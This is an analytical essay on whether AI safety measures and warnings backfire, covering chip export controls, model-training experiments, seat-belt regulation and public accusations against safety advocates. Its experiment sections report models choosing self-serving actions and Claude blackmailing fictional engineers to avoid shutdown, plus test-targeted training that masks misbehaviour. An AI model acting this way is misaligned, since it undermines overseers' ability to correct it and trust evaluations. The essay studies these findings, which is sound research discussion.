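Suppose the critics are right that strict controls would turn slow growth into fast growth. America's advantage would then be larger under the strict policy in the years before 2030, and fivefold under either policy in 2030. But it would be shrinking much faster under the strict policy, having fallen from twelvefold to fivefold in three years, compared with sevenfold to fivefold under the other. If those trends continued, the strict policy would backfire soon after 2030.

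Whether that matters depends on when the competition is settled. If AI systems become powerful enough to settle it by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in 2032 will be too late. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that such systems would arrive in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic now talks about 2028. Long-run harms should count for more each time the date is postponed.

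### What would count as backfire

The rental restrictions offer a better test than the original controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed an American licence to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule followed a scandal over how American chips were reaching Chinese customers, so its timing depended less on the progress of Chinese AI than the timing of most controls does.

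Chip shortages should also affect some companies more than others. The analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most because they own few data centres, while Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are better prepared. Researchers could compare the two groups, as researchers did for states with more and less OxyContin misuse. If shortages make laboratories more efficient, the start-ups should make the largest gains in performance per chip. If shortages mainly slow laboratories down, the start-ups should fall further behind the larger companies. The large companies also rented chips abroad, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

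For the controls as a whole, these are the results to watch for:

| Measure | Points towards backfire | Points away from backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | Rises well above 5% | Falls to 2% or less |
| SMIC's manufacturing process | Catches up using Chinese equipment | Stays years behind |
| Gap between Chinese and American models | Shrinks although rental and smuggling have stopped | Grows beyond the usual seven months |
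| Chinese companies' choice when they are free to buy Nvidia's chips | They prefer Chinese chips | They go back to Nvidia |

Even if every result pointed towards backfire, subsidies could be the cause. Researchers could check this by comparing chipmaking with other Chinese industries that received similar support but faced no American controls. If chipmakers caught up with foreign rivals much faster than those industries did, the controls would be a more likely cause. Analysts should choose the measures and thresholds now, because CSIS warns that without them people alternate between praising the controls and condemning them.

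## Experiments in which safety measures made AI models behave worse

Researchers can train the same AI model twice, once with a safety measure and once without it, so that the two copies differ only in ways the researchers choose. They can ask each copy the same thousand questions, or run the same conversation many times to see how much the results vary by chance. If the copy with the safety measure behaves worse by more than chance would explain, the measure made that model worse. Chip controls can't be tested this way because nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without them, so people have to argue about what would otherwise have happened.

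### Does writing about dangerous AI make models dangerous?

Language models learn from internet text that includes warnings about AI, research on how AI might deceive people, and novels about murderous computers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that models learn from this text how people expect AIs to behave, and then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and it would mean that writing about the dangers of AI helps to create them.

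In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text filtered by software to remove documents about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the text. The others got ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Some of these models got documents in which AIs behaved badly, and others got documents in which AIs behaved well.

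The team then asked each model 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an acceptable action and one that would serve an AI's own ends, such as designing its successor to be loyal to itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The team kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect spread to new situations.

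The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the result after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Text about AI | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
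| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs added only in the last tenth | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The results in the first column support the worry. However, adding documents about misaligned AIs throughout training had no effect on the held-back questions, so that model may have learned only what AIs do in particular situations. When the team added the documents near the end of training, the effect was much larger and extended to the held-back questions.

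After post-training, however, the model trained from the start on text about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model, 21% of the time compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when the same kind of text was introduced near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted through post-training.

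The team trained each model only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of chip time and cost roughly $35,000. Their error margins cover different wordings of the questions but not differences between training runs, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 34% and 21% was due to chance.

### How closely the added text resembles safety writing

The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly 40,000 books of 100,000 words each, which is probably far more than the whole field of AI safety has published. But the ordinary web text already contained about nine times as much material that the filter classed as related to AI, so the added documents did not dominate the AI-related text.

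A bigger problem is that the text differs in kind from real safety writing. For each covered question, the team generated an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and took the misaligned option. Real safety writing seldom repeats one scenario thousands of times, and much of it explains how bad behaviour could arise, reports tests of whether it does, and proposes ways to prevent it.

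Some safety writing may more closely resemble the documents about aligned AIs, which often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Training on those documents cut the misaligned rate to 9%, so discussing misalignment doesn't have to cause it. For models trained on them, also removing the other text about AI made little difference. After post-training, the rate was 7% with the removal and 9% without it.

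The filtered model is better evidence about real writing, because the team removed text that was already on the web. But the filter caught news, fiction and research, so the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't show how much harm safety researchers' writing did. A better test would remove only safety writing from one copy's training data, only fiction from a second copy's, and the same amount of unrelated text from a third copy's.

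Anthropic has blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" for the behaviour of its own models, some of which had blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down (quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say that Claude most likely learned these expectations about AI from science fiction.

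Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name, as we would expect if it was falling back on general ideas about AI characters. Further training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that the remedy works but weaker evidence about the cause, because good examples might help wherever the bad behaviour came from. Nobody removed the dark science fiction from the training data to see whether the blackmail stopped. If science fiction is the main source, safety researchers are responsible for only a small part of the problem.

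Kutasov and colleagues report a clearer problem with one kind of safety training. When they trained a model on situations resembling their tests, the best version cut misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to about 3%, but this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader set of checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The training made the tests less informative without making the model worse, so a company that relied on the tests could develop the false sense of security that Karnofsky worries about.

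### A safety prompt in 16 languages

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui claims that a safety measure makes AI models behave worse in some languages and better in others. Fukui calls this "alignment backfire" (iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment). The evidence comes from 1,584 simulated conversations. In each one, ten copies of a language model played people in a closed facility, where events escalated over 15 rounds from social friction to sexual coercion, punishment and enforced silence.

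The safety measure was a prompt of about 200 tokens that told some or all of the ten agents to refuse to take part in harmful situations, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure. The experiments therefore tested an instruction added to already trained models, not safety training.

Software counted three things in what the agents wrote: sexual words, protective words, and signs of private thought, such as text in parentheses or between asterisks. Fukui converted each count to standard deviations and combined them into an index of "collective pathology":

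pathology = private thought + sexual words − protective words

In the first study, of 150 conversations, Fukui varied how many of the ten agents received the prompt. As that number rose from zero to ten, the index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. A second study, of 1,174 conversations, covered 16 languages. The index fell in eight and rose in the other eight, most in Dutch, Italian and French. However, the upward trend across those last eight languages was not statistically significant.

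### Did the agents behave worse, or only write differently?

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose the prompt increases private thought by 1.5 standard deviations and protective words by 0.5, and leaves sexual words unchanged. The index rises by 1, although the agents have become more protective. Something like this may have happened, because Fukui found that the prompt's effect on private thought differed significantly between the two groups of languages, but its effects on sexual and protective words did not. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect how often agents used parentheses and asterisks, which writers use differently in different languages.

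Some of the agents' behaviour suggests that the prompt helped. When the facility ordered everyone to be silent, 52% of Japanese-speaking agents refused without the prompt and 74% refused with it. Fukui objects that they mostly appealed to togetherness and didn't defend anyone in particular. But about 89% of protective remarks in Japanese appealed to togetherness in this way whether or not the agents had the prompt, so the prompt didn't cause it. The prompt did increase the number of group words for each word about an individual, from 27 to 181. That might leave a victim without support, but we can't tell from a word count whether it did.

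Fukui also reports that "dissociation", a gap between what agents say and what they do, increased in 15 of the 16 languages. The dissociation index adds private thought and protective words, then subtracts sexual words. If private thought stays the same and agents follow the prompt by using more protective words and fewer sexual ones, dissociation rises by exactly as much as pathology falls. The increase may therefore mostly show that the prompt worked.

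In the English results, pathology fell by 2.49 and dissociation rose by about 1.40. Adding the two indices cancels out everything except private thought, which counts twice, so private thought appears to have fallen by about half a standard deviation. It is hard to see why this combination should count as a hidden harm from safety measures.

The language of the prompt might also explain the Japanese result. All the agents received the prompt in English, even when they were conversing in Japanese, and Fukui acknowledges that this alone might account for the result. Repeating the experiment with a Japanese prompt would test that.

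The Japanese result came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. When Fukui tested GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model in 80 further conversations, the pathology index fell slightly in Japanese for both, though not significantly. This is only weak evidence against the original finding, because the prompt did not noticeably increase either model's use of protective words.

A companion paper with the same main title, *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), describes a better measure of withdrawal. In each turn, an agent must speak publicly, whisper to one other agent or think privately, so an agent that thinks privately gives up a chance to speak. But this paper is also by Fukui, and no other team appears to have repeated the experiments. The first study of corrections also reported a striking backfire, which larger studies did not find.

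Fukui has published the conversations, so another team could ask Japanese speakers to read them without knowing which agents had the prompt. The readers could judge whether anyone protected the victims and whether the coercion succeeded. If they found that coercion succeeded more often with the prompt, that would be much better evidence of harm than the index.

### Safety training and racial bias

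*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested for racial bias, which developers deliberately try to reduce, in two versions of Llama 3 70B, one from before alignment training and one from after. It used 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, for example that "black" is related to a revolver. Implicit prompts asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

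After alignment, agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, as developers would hope. In the implicit test, where random matching would give 50%, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. If both tests measure racial bias, alignment made the bias less visible but stronger.

The second test may not measure racial bias, because "black" and "white" are also colours. Sun and colleagues found that the aligned model tended to process the words as colours, and they suggest that it therefore failed to apply what it had learned about avoiding racism. But a model that processes the words as colours might match "black" with a revolver simply because many revolvers are black. When the researchers used names that suggest a person's race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model gave stereotyped answers only 38.5% of the time. That result is probably more relevant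 than the 91.4% to an employer using AI to sort job applications.

The baseline scores are also uncertain, because a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may answer partly at random, which would pull its scores towards 50%. Alignment training could then have revealed an existing association.

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two smaller Llama models during alignment training and found that explicit bias fell while implicit bias stayed roughly stable. This supports the claim that alignment training can miss implicit bias, but not that it generally makes implicit bias worse. Other researchers have found that training a model's visible reasoning to look safe can leave bad behaviour in place and make it harder to notice.

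### From one model to deployed systems

An experiment can provide strong evidence that a measure made one model behave worse on one test, but little evidence about the systems people use. Tice's models were about as capable as Llama 2, a 2023 model, and they only chose between two written answers. They were not capable enough for the long tasks in which a modern AI agent might do serious damage.

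The effect of text about misaligned AIs also changed direction depending on when it appeared in training and whether post-training followed. An AI company that arranged its data differently, or used more post-training, might get the opposite result from the same text. Companies could test this by training small models on their own data, with and without safety writing, and then applying their usual post-training. At $35,000 a model, ten of each kind would cost about $700,000, which is very little for a leading AI company. These runs would also show how much the results vary by chance.

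AI safety research might have improved deployed models overall even if safety writing makes them worse. Tice and colleagues took their test questions from safety writing, and they credit essays by Alex Turner, Joe Carlsmith and others with inspiring the experiments that led to a remedy. Suppose safety writing raises a model's misaligned rate by five percentage points and a remedy from the same field lowers it by 25. The writing has done partial harm, but the field has reduced the rate by 20 points, unless someone else would have found the remedy anyway. A full account would also include how warnings affected investors, founders and governments, which no experiment on a model can measure.

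## How opponents of AI safety policy use backfire claims

Few people who argue in public that AI safety has backfired rely on experiments. Many use a form of argument much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, traced it back to critics of the French Revolution. He divided the standard objections to reform into three kinds:

- **Perversity:** the reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want.
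- **Futility:** the reform will change nothing that matters.
- **Jeopardy:** the reform will endanger something valuable that people have already achieved, such as individual liberty.

Only the perversity argument is a claim of backfire. Futility means the reform fails, and jeopardy means it harms some other outcome. An opponent of a minimum wage might say that workers will earn less in total because employers will hire fewer of them (perversity), that prices will rise until workers can buy no more than before (futility), or that the law will weaken people's freedom to negotiate their own contracts (jeopardy).

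Hirschman thought opponents of reform liked the perversity argument because it let them accept the reformers' popular goal and attack only the method. Similarly, few politicians want to say that AI should be less safe, but it is easy to say that a safety law would make AI more dangerous.

Acting on a mistaken backfire claim can do harm too. In early nineteenth-century England, critics of the Poor Laws argued that giving people public money created poverty by rewarding idleness. Parliament responded in 1834 by making harsh workhouses the only form of help. According to Hirschman, the results were so cruel that they discredited the argument for a long time.

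Hirschman accepted that perverse effects sometimes occur, but thought they were much rarer than critics claimed, partly because governments revise most policies repeatedly and can notice mistakes. About one in 26 of the crime prevention studies counted found significant harm, which fits his view. But people can take decades to act on bad results, as they did with prison visits. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three objections, but that they are often speculation.

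Hirschman noted that any group out of power, not only conservatives, may use the perversity argument against the people in charge. In the dispute over AI, both the right and the left use it.

### Seat belts and riskier driving

In 1966 the United States introduced its first car safety rules, which required manufacturers to fit seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. He concluded that drivers who felt safer drove more recklessly, so there were more accidents, though each was less dangerous to the people in the car.

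Suppose that without the rules 900 car occupants and 100 pedestrians would die in a year. If seat belts save 50 occupants and reckless driving kills 50 more pedestrians, the total is still 1,000. The rules have done partial harm, to pedestrians, and failed to reduce deaths overall. They have backfired only if we judge them by the number of accidents. On deaths, at least, Peltzman's result was therefore closer to Hirschman's futility argument than to his perversity argument.

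Later research found a smaller reaction from drivers. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the protection from the devices appeared to far outweigh it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) report that most tests had found some such reaction, though those tests relied on totals for whole regions or countries.

Other economists studied mandatory seat belt laws. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government's estimate, and found no significant support for the theory that wearing a belt makes people drive less carefully. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and found that laws letting police stop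 drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%.

Anderson and colleagues also looked at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's seat belt can't protect. These deaths should rise if belts encourage reckless driving, but they rose in only a few of the analyses. This doesn't directly retest Peltzman's result, because a law about wearing belts differs from a rule about fitting them. But it makes it much harder to believe that riskier driving completely cancels the benefit of belts.

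Opponents of regulation used Peltzman's finding to support their case. In 1975 the Liberty Fund sponsored a conference on it for 40 professors of law and economics, and the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that people who trusted government needed to be "hit over the head with the facts" before they would listen to arguments from principle. The profile emphasised the increase in accidents but acknowledged that fewer drivers had died.

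Peltzman later called the study "primitive" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still thinks every regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, but he called it "ridiculous" to read him as an opponent of seat belts.

### Three accusations about AI

One accusation is that warnings about AI are a sales pitch. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of business customers access to Claude Mythos, which it said had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman compared Anthropic's marketing to telling people you have built a bomb and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. He conceded some safety concerns were legitimate, but said fear was probably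 the most effective way to justify keeping AI in a few people's hands.

The accusation became more common after Coxon's resignation that September. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that the companies giving the warnings were also raising money on a historic scale. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story the industry itself has imposed.

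A second accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Alexander rejects this accusation but considers it the most popular. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called the alarm a ploy by major companies and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

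A safety rule can favour large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small companies. People who worry about regulatory capture can also still support regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares the worry and wants the government to regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause.

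The third accusation is that regulation would give China the lead in AI. Trump's response to the September warnings, that America must stay ahead, relies on this idea. In Hirschman's terms it is a jeopardy argument, because the lead is a different outcome from safety. It becomes a backfire claim only if the critic adds that losing the lead would make AI more dangerous, perhaps because Chinese companies would be less careful.

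The size of the delay also matters. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If a testing rule delayed each American model by one month, and companies kept working on the next model in the meantime, the lead would shrink to about six months. A critic who says the rule would give China the lead needs to explain how China would make up the remaining six months.

### Critics with and without an industry interest

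Part of the AI industry pays for campaigns against regulation. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 posts on X into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine increased sharply after Coxon resigned. Many of the posts came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, funds some of this political work.

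The funding is a good reason to ask who is behind a message, but the posts are weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Coxon's announcement had 173 million views, so critics would have posted more about AI safety even if nobody had organised them. Johnston also searched for accounts that were promoting these attacks, so the collection can't show what proportion of all critics have industry ties. Shared drafts or instructions would be better evidence of coordination. Johnston found critics with no known ties too, including a few on the left, and acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI.

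The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of extinction backfires through a "Streisand effect", drawing attention to the thing it opposes. It says the warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage people to adopt them and support the idea of an arms race with China. AI Now wants to reduce the industry's power, so nobody can fairly dismiss its argument as lobbying for AI companies. But it offers no figures to show that warnings increased adoption, so the mechanism is still argued rather than demonstrated.

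Writers on the left disagree about warnings of AI catastrophe. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls them "criti-hype", a term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A day later, Leigh Phillips replied in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the left must not ignore the danger. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against part of this claim, since headlines about catastrophe didn't make readers less worried about AI's immediate harms. But the experiments didn't test whether such warnings lead lawmakers with limited time to neglect those harms, which may be the more serious concern.

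### Sincerity, benefit and effect

These disputes often merge three questions. Suppose a man who sells smoke alarms warns his neighbours about fires. He may be sincerely afraid of fires, earn money from the warning and save lives, all at once. He may also be sincere and do harm, if people who buy his alarms become careless with candles. Each question needs its own evidence:

| Question | Useful evidence | What it leaves open |
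|---|---|---|
| Do the speakers believe what they say? | Private messages, and what they said before they could profit from it | Whether they are right, and whether speaking does good |
| Do they benefit? | Sales, investment, job applications and the terms of new laws | Whether they spoke for that reason |
| What effect do their words have? | Comparisons of people who heard the warning with similar people who didn't | What the speakers intended |

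Some of the best critics separate the motives behind AI warnings from their effects. Seymour writes that he doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, and Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write that talk of extinction can help AI companies by making their products sound sophisticated, attracting staff and investors, and encouraging rules that keep out competitors. They add that academics with no stake in these companies can promote corporate interests without meaning to.

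Altman's complaint about Mythos is mainly about motives and benefits. Even if Anthropic restricted the model partly to impress customers, the restriction may have given software makers time to fix flaws before criminals could find them. To judge the effect, we would need to know how many flaws the software makers fixed in that time and how soon criminals had access to a similar model.

Sacks's suggestion that someone orchestrated Coxon's resignation is also about motives. Messages in which Anthropic planned the announcement would be strong evidence of this. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown appeared four days after the resignation, which is weak evidence because he could have been responding to the public reaction. Proof of a plan would damage Coxon's credibility, but it wouldn't show that AI is safe or that the warning did harm.

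### How much an interested speaker's word is worth

If someone would make a claim whether or not it was true, hearing them make it tells us almost nothing. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a safety bill would put many start-ups out of business, and then hear one of these statements:

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the bill would do this | Chance of hearing it if the bill wouldn't | Our new estimate |
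|---|---|---|---|
| An investor who opposes all AI regulation says it would | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| An economist with no stake says it would | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| The same investor says it wouldn't | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The investor's warning barely changes the estimate and certainly doesn't lower it below 30%, although people often treat a speaker's financial interest as evidence that their claim is false. An investor's statement that the bill would do no such harm is stronger evidence, because it goes against their interest.

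The same rule applies to Altman, who competes with Anthropic and would have reason to call its warnings marketing even if they were accurate. It also applies to Anthropic when it announces that its model is dangerously powerful. Writers who have opposed technology companies for years have no money at stake, but some might also criticise a new warning regardless of the facts.

Other people can, however, check any data that an interested speaker offers. If Anthropic reports a security flaw, the software's makers can find out whether it exists. Other economists corrected Peltzman's conclusion by doing further research; pointing out that opponents of regulation liked it would not have corrected it. Interested speakers may still select their data, so it is worth asking what they left out.

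Sacks's objection to the October bill can be partly checked. The bill would apply to models whose training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. If that amount of computing costs $10 million today and gets 30% cheaper every year, it would cost about $1.7 million in five years, and many more start-ups could afford it. The objection is therefore plausible, whatever Sacks's motives are. It is also an argument for raising the threshold over time, and Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to the leading companies.

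Who funded a study matters less when the result goes against the funder's likely preferences. The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours less regulation, helped fund the study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that seat belt laws save lives.

### Accusations that contradict each other

Opponents of AI safety policy say that warnings inflate the industry, and also that the rules these warnings lead to would destroy it. The accusations predict different winners and losers:

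| Accusation | Leading AI companies | Smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise AI | Gain | Gain |
| Warnings lead to rules that protect the leading companies | Gain | Lose |
| Warnings lead to rules that cripple the industry | Lose | Lose |

Several of these effects could occur at different times. A warning might attract investors this year and lead to a strict law that drives them away three years later. But a critic who believes this should say when each effect will happen and which will be larger. Otherwise, any change in the industry's fortunes would seem to confirm the theory. The market's mixed reaction in September 2026 can't show which row is right.

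The accusations about China also conflict. AI Now blames talk of extinction for encouraging an arms race, while supporters of rapid development fear that it will make America lose that race. Both could be partly right if warnings led to tighter export controls on chips and also to rules that slowed American companies.

Hirschman observed that the perversity and futility arguments usually come from different critics, because it is hard for one person to say that a reform will both do great harm and have no effect. Contradictions between Seymour and Sacks are therefore not evidence that either is dishonest. The problem is more serious when one person or campaign uses whichever accusation suits the audience. Counting the accounts in Johnston's collection of posts that made incompatible claims could help show how common this is.

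Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), but he also said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down without asking for anything in return. These positions are compatible if he means that companies that believe their own warnings should act on them without waiting for a law. That argument is weaker if the danger comes from competition, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful one.

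If a critic's claims really contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. For example, if a campaign says a bill would both enrich Anthropic and bankrupt it, the bill might still do one of the two.

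## How safety advocates answer and dismiss backfire claims

Safety advocates can also contradict themselves when they respond to claims that their work did harm. Their stake in the matter doesn't show whether their answer is sound. A better check is whether they would accept the same argument if it supported the opposite conclusion. Motivated reasoning means applying a stricter test to unwelcome conclusions than to welcome ones. An advocate is doing this if they demand a controlled comparison before admitting that a warning did harm, but credit the same warning with a new law simply because the law came afterwards.

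### Would someone else have done it?

In the 2023 exchange about ChatGPT, Habryka recalled that defenders of RLHF research had told him the research probably wouldn't happen without them. He took this to rule out the defence that others would have done the work anyway.

The two claims conflict because replaceability affects credit and blame alike. Suppose a team develops a training method. In each year that companies have the method, it prevents 10 accidents but causes 12, because companies release their systems sooner. If someone else would have developed it later, the team is responsible only for the years in between:

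| Delay without the team | Accidents prevented | Accidents caused | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 | 36 | 6 more |
| 6 months | 5 | 6 | 1 more |
| 3 years for the benefit, 6 months for the harm | 30 | 6 | 24 fewer |

A shorter delay makes the harm smaller but can't turn it into a benefit. The team's effect looks beneficial only in the last row, where the team assumes it was hard to replace when it did good and easy to replace when it did harm. Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming advocates for companies that might have existed anyway while dismissing safety research as something those companies would have paid for themselves.

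Christiano was more consistent. He thought someone else would probably have developed RLHF, and that this reduced both the value of his work and the harm it did. Much of the research that built on RLHF worked poorly with GPT-3 and succeeded only later, so he took seriously the argument that he could have left the method to others and worked on something else in the meantime.

A safety advocate can legitimately argue that the harm would have happened anyway but the benefit would not, if the two come from different pieces of work. Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company spends half her time improving its product and half testing it for dangerous behaviour. If she left, the company might immediately find someone else to do the product work but never replace the testing.

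Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, needs a distinction like this for an argument he made to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He expects that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because people who want to win the race would take the investment and much of the talent. He thinks the world would be worse off on balance, but he also said that when all of a company's safety staff leave, it moves other employees into safety work. Safety staff are therefore partly replaceable too, and his argument depends on how much worse their replacements are. Staffing records from companies that have lost many safety researchers could show how quickly they filled each kind of job and who filled it.

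### Answers about motives

Alexander wrote *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* in October 2026 to answer accusations that AI companies' warnings are a sales pitch, a distraction or an attempt at regulatory capture. He points out that experts outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also lists people who left AI companies and then warned about the danger. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

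Alexander's other main point is that company leaders had these fears before they ran companies. In 2017, while an employee at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate.

This is good evidence against a plot. The survey is more convincing than the list of people who quit, since Alexander chose whom to include. To establish his claim that company employees are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, he would need to compare how often each group does so.

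None of this shows that the warnings were harmless, and some of it fits the backfire claim rather well. If warnings helped start the race, the founders must have believed them. Amodei feared an arms race in 2017 and founded a competitor to OpenAI four years later, as we might expect if fear of AI led sincere people to build it. Alexander also argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb", but that doesn't rule out an accidental backfire.

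Alexander was answering an accusation about motives, so he did not need to discuss unintended effects. But other advocates would be wrong to use his essay against critics who do not make that accusation. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) accepts that AI is dangerous but suggests that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Reason similarly objects to the decisions that fear of AI has produced.

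Yudkowsky and Soares answer the accusation that AI warnings are a sales pitch on the website for their book, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They argue that executives' motives have no bearing on how very intelligent machines would behave. This is correct, and whether a warning backfired likewise has no bearing on whether it is true. But a true warning can still do harm, so its truth doesn't show that giving it helped.

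They also write that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and told them the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. That counts in their favour, but it also means they had direct contact with the founders, who went ahead anyway. The conversations may have spurred Altman and Musk on, as critics would suspect, or the two may already have made up their minds. Notes from before and after those conversations would help to show which.

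The same page does include some evidence about effects. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity, but not extinction. That would be strange if he thought talk of extinction was good for business. But it is weak evidence, because he signed the public statement about extinction the same year.

### Experiments on motivated reasoning

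To test for political bias, psychologists often show people two versions of a study, with identical methods but opposite results. In the 1979 death penalty study, supporters and opponents both thought the research was better when its results agreed with them.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 American experiments of this general kind, with more than 18,000 participants. The average correlation between how welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it was 0.245. If equal numbers of people saw each version, this is a difference of about half a standard deviation, so the average person who saw the welcome version would rate it more highly than about 69% of those who saw the unwelcome one. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased. In a separate survey of 951 people, Democrats and Republicans each thought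 the other party was much more biased than their own.

Critics of this research object that people can reasonably doubt a study because it contradicts what they already know. Suppose an advocate has good grounds for being 90% sure that a safety measure helps. Suppose also that half of all studies are good and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. If a new study finds that the measure helps, the advocate should think there is a 62% chance that the study is good. If it finds that the measure does harm, the advocate should think there is only a 26% chance. An observer might easily call this motivated reasoning, even though the advocate is unbiased and the study's methods are the same in both cases.

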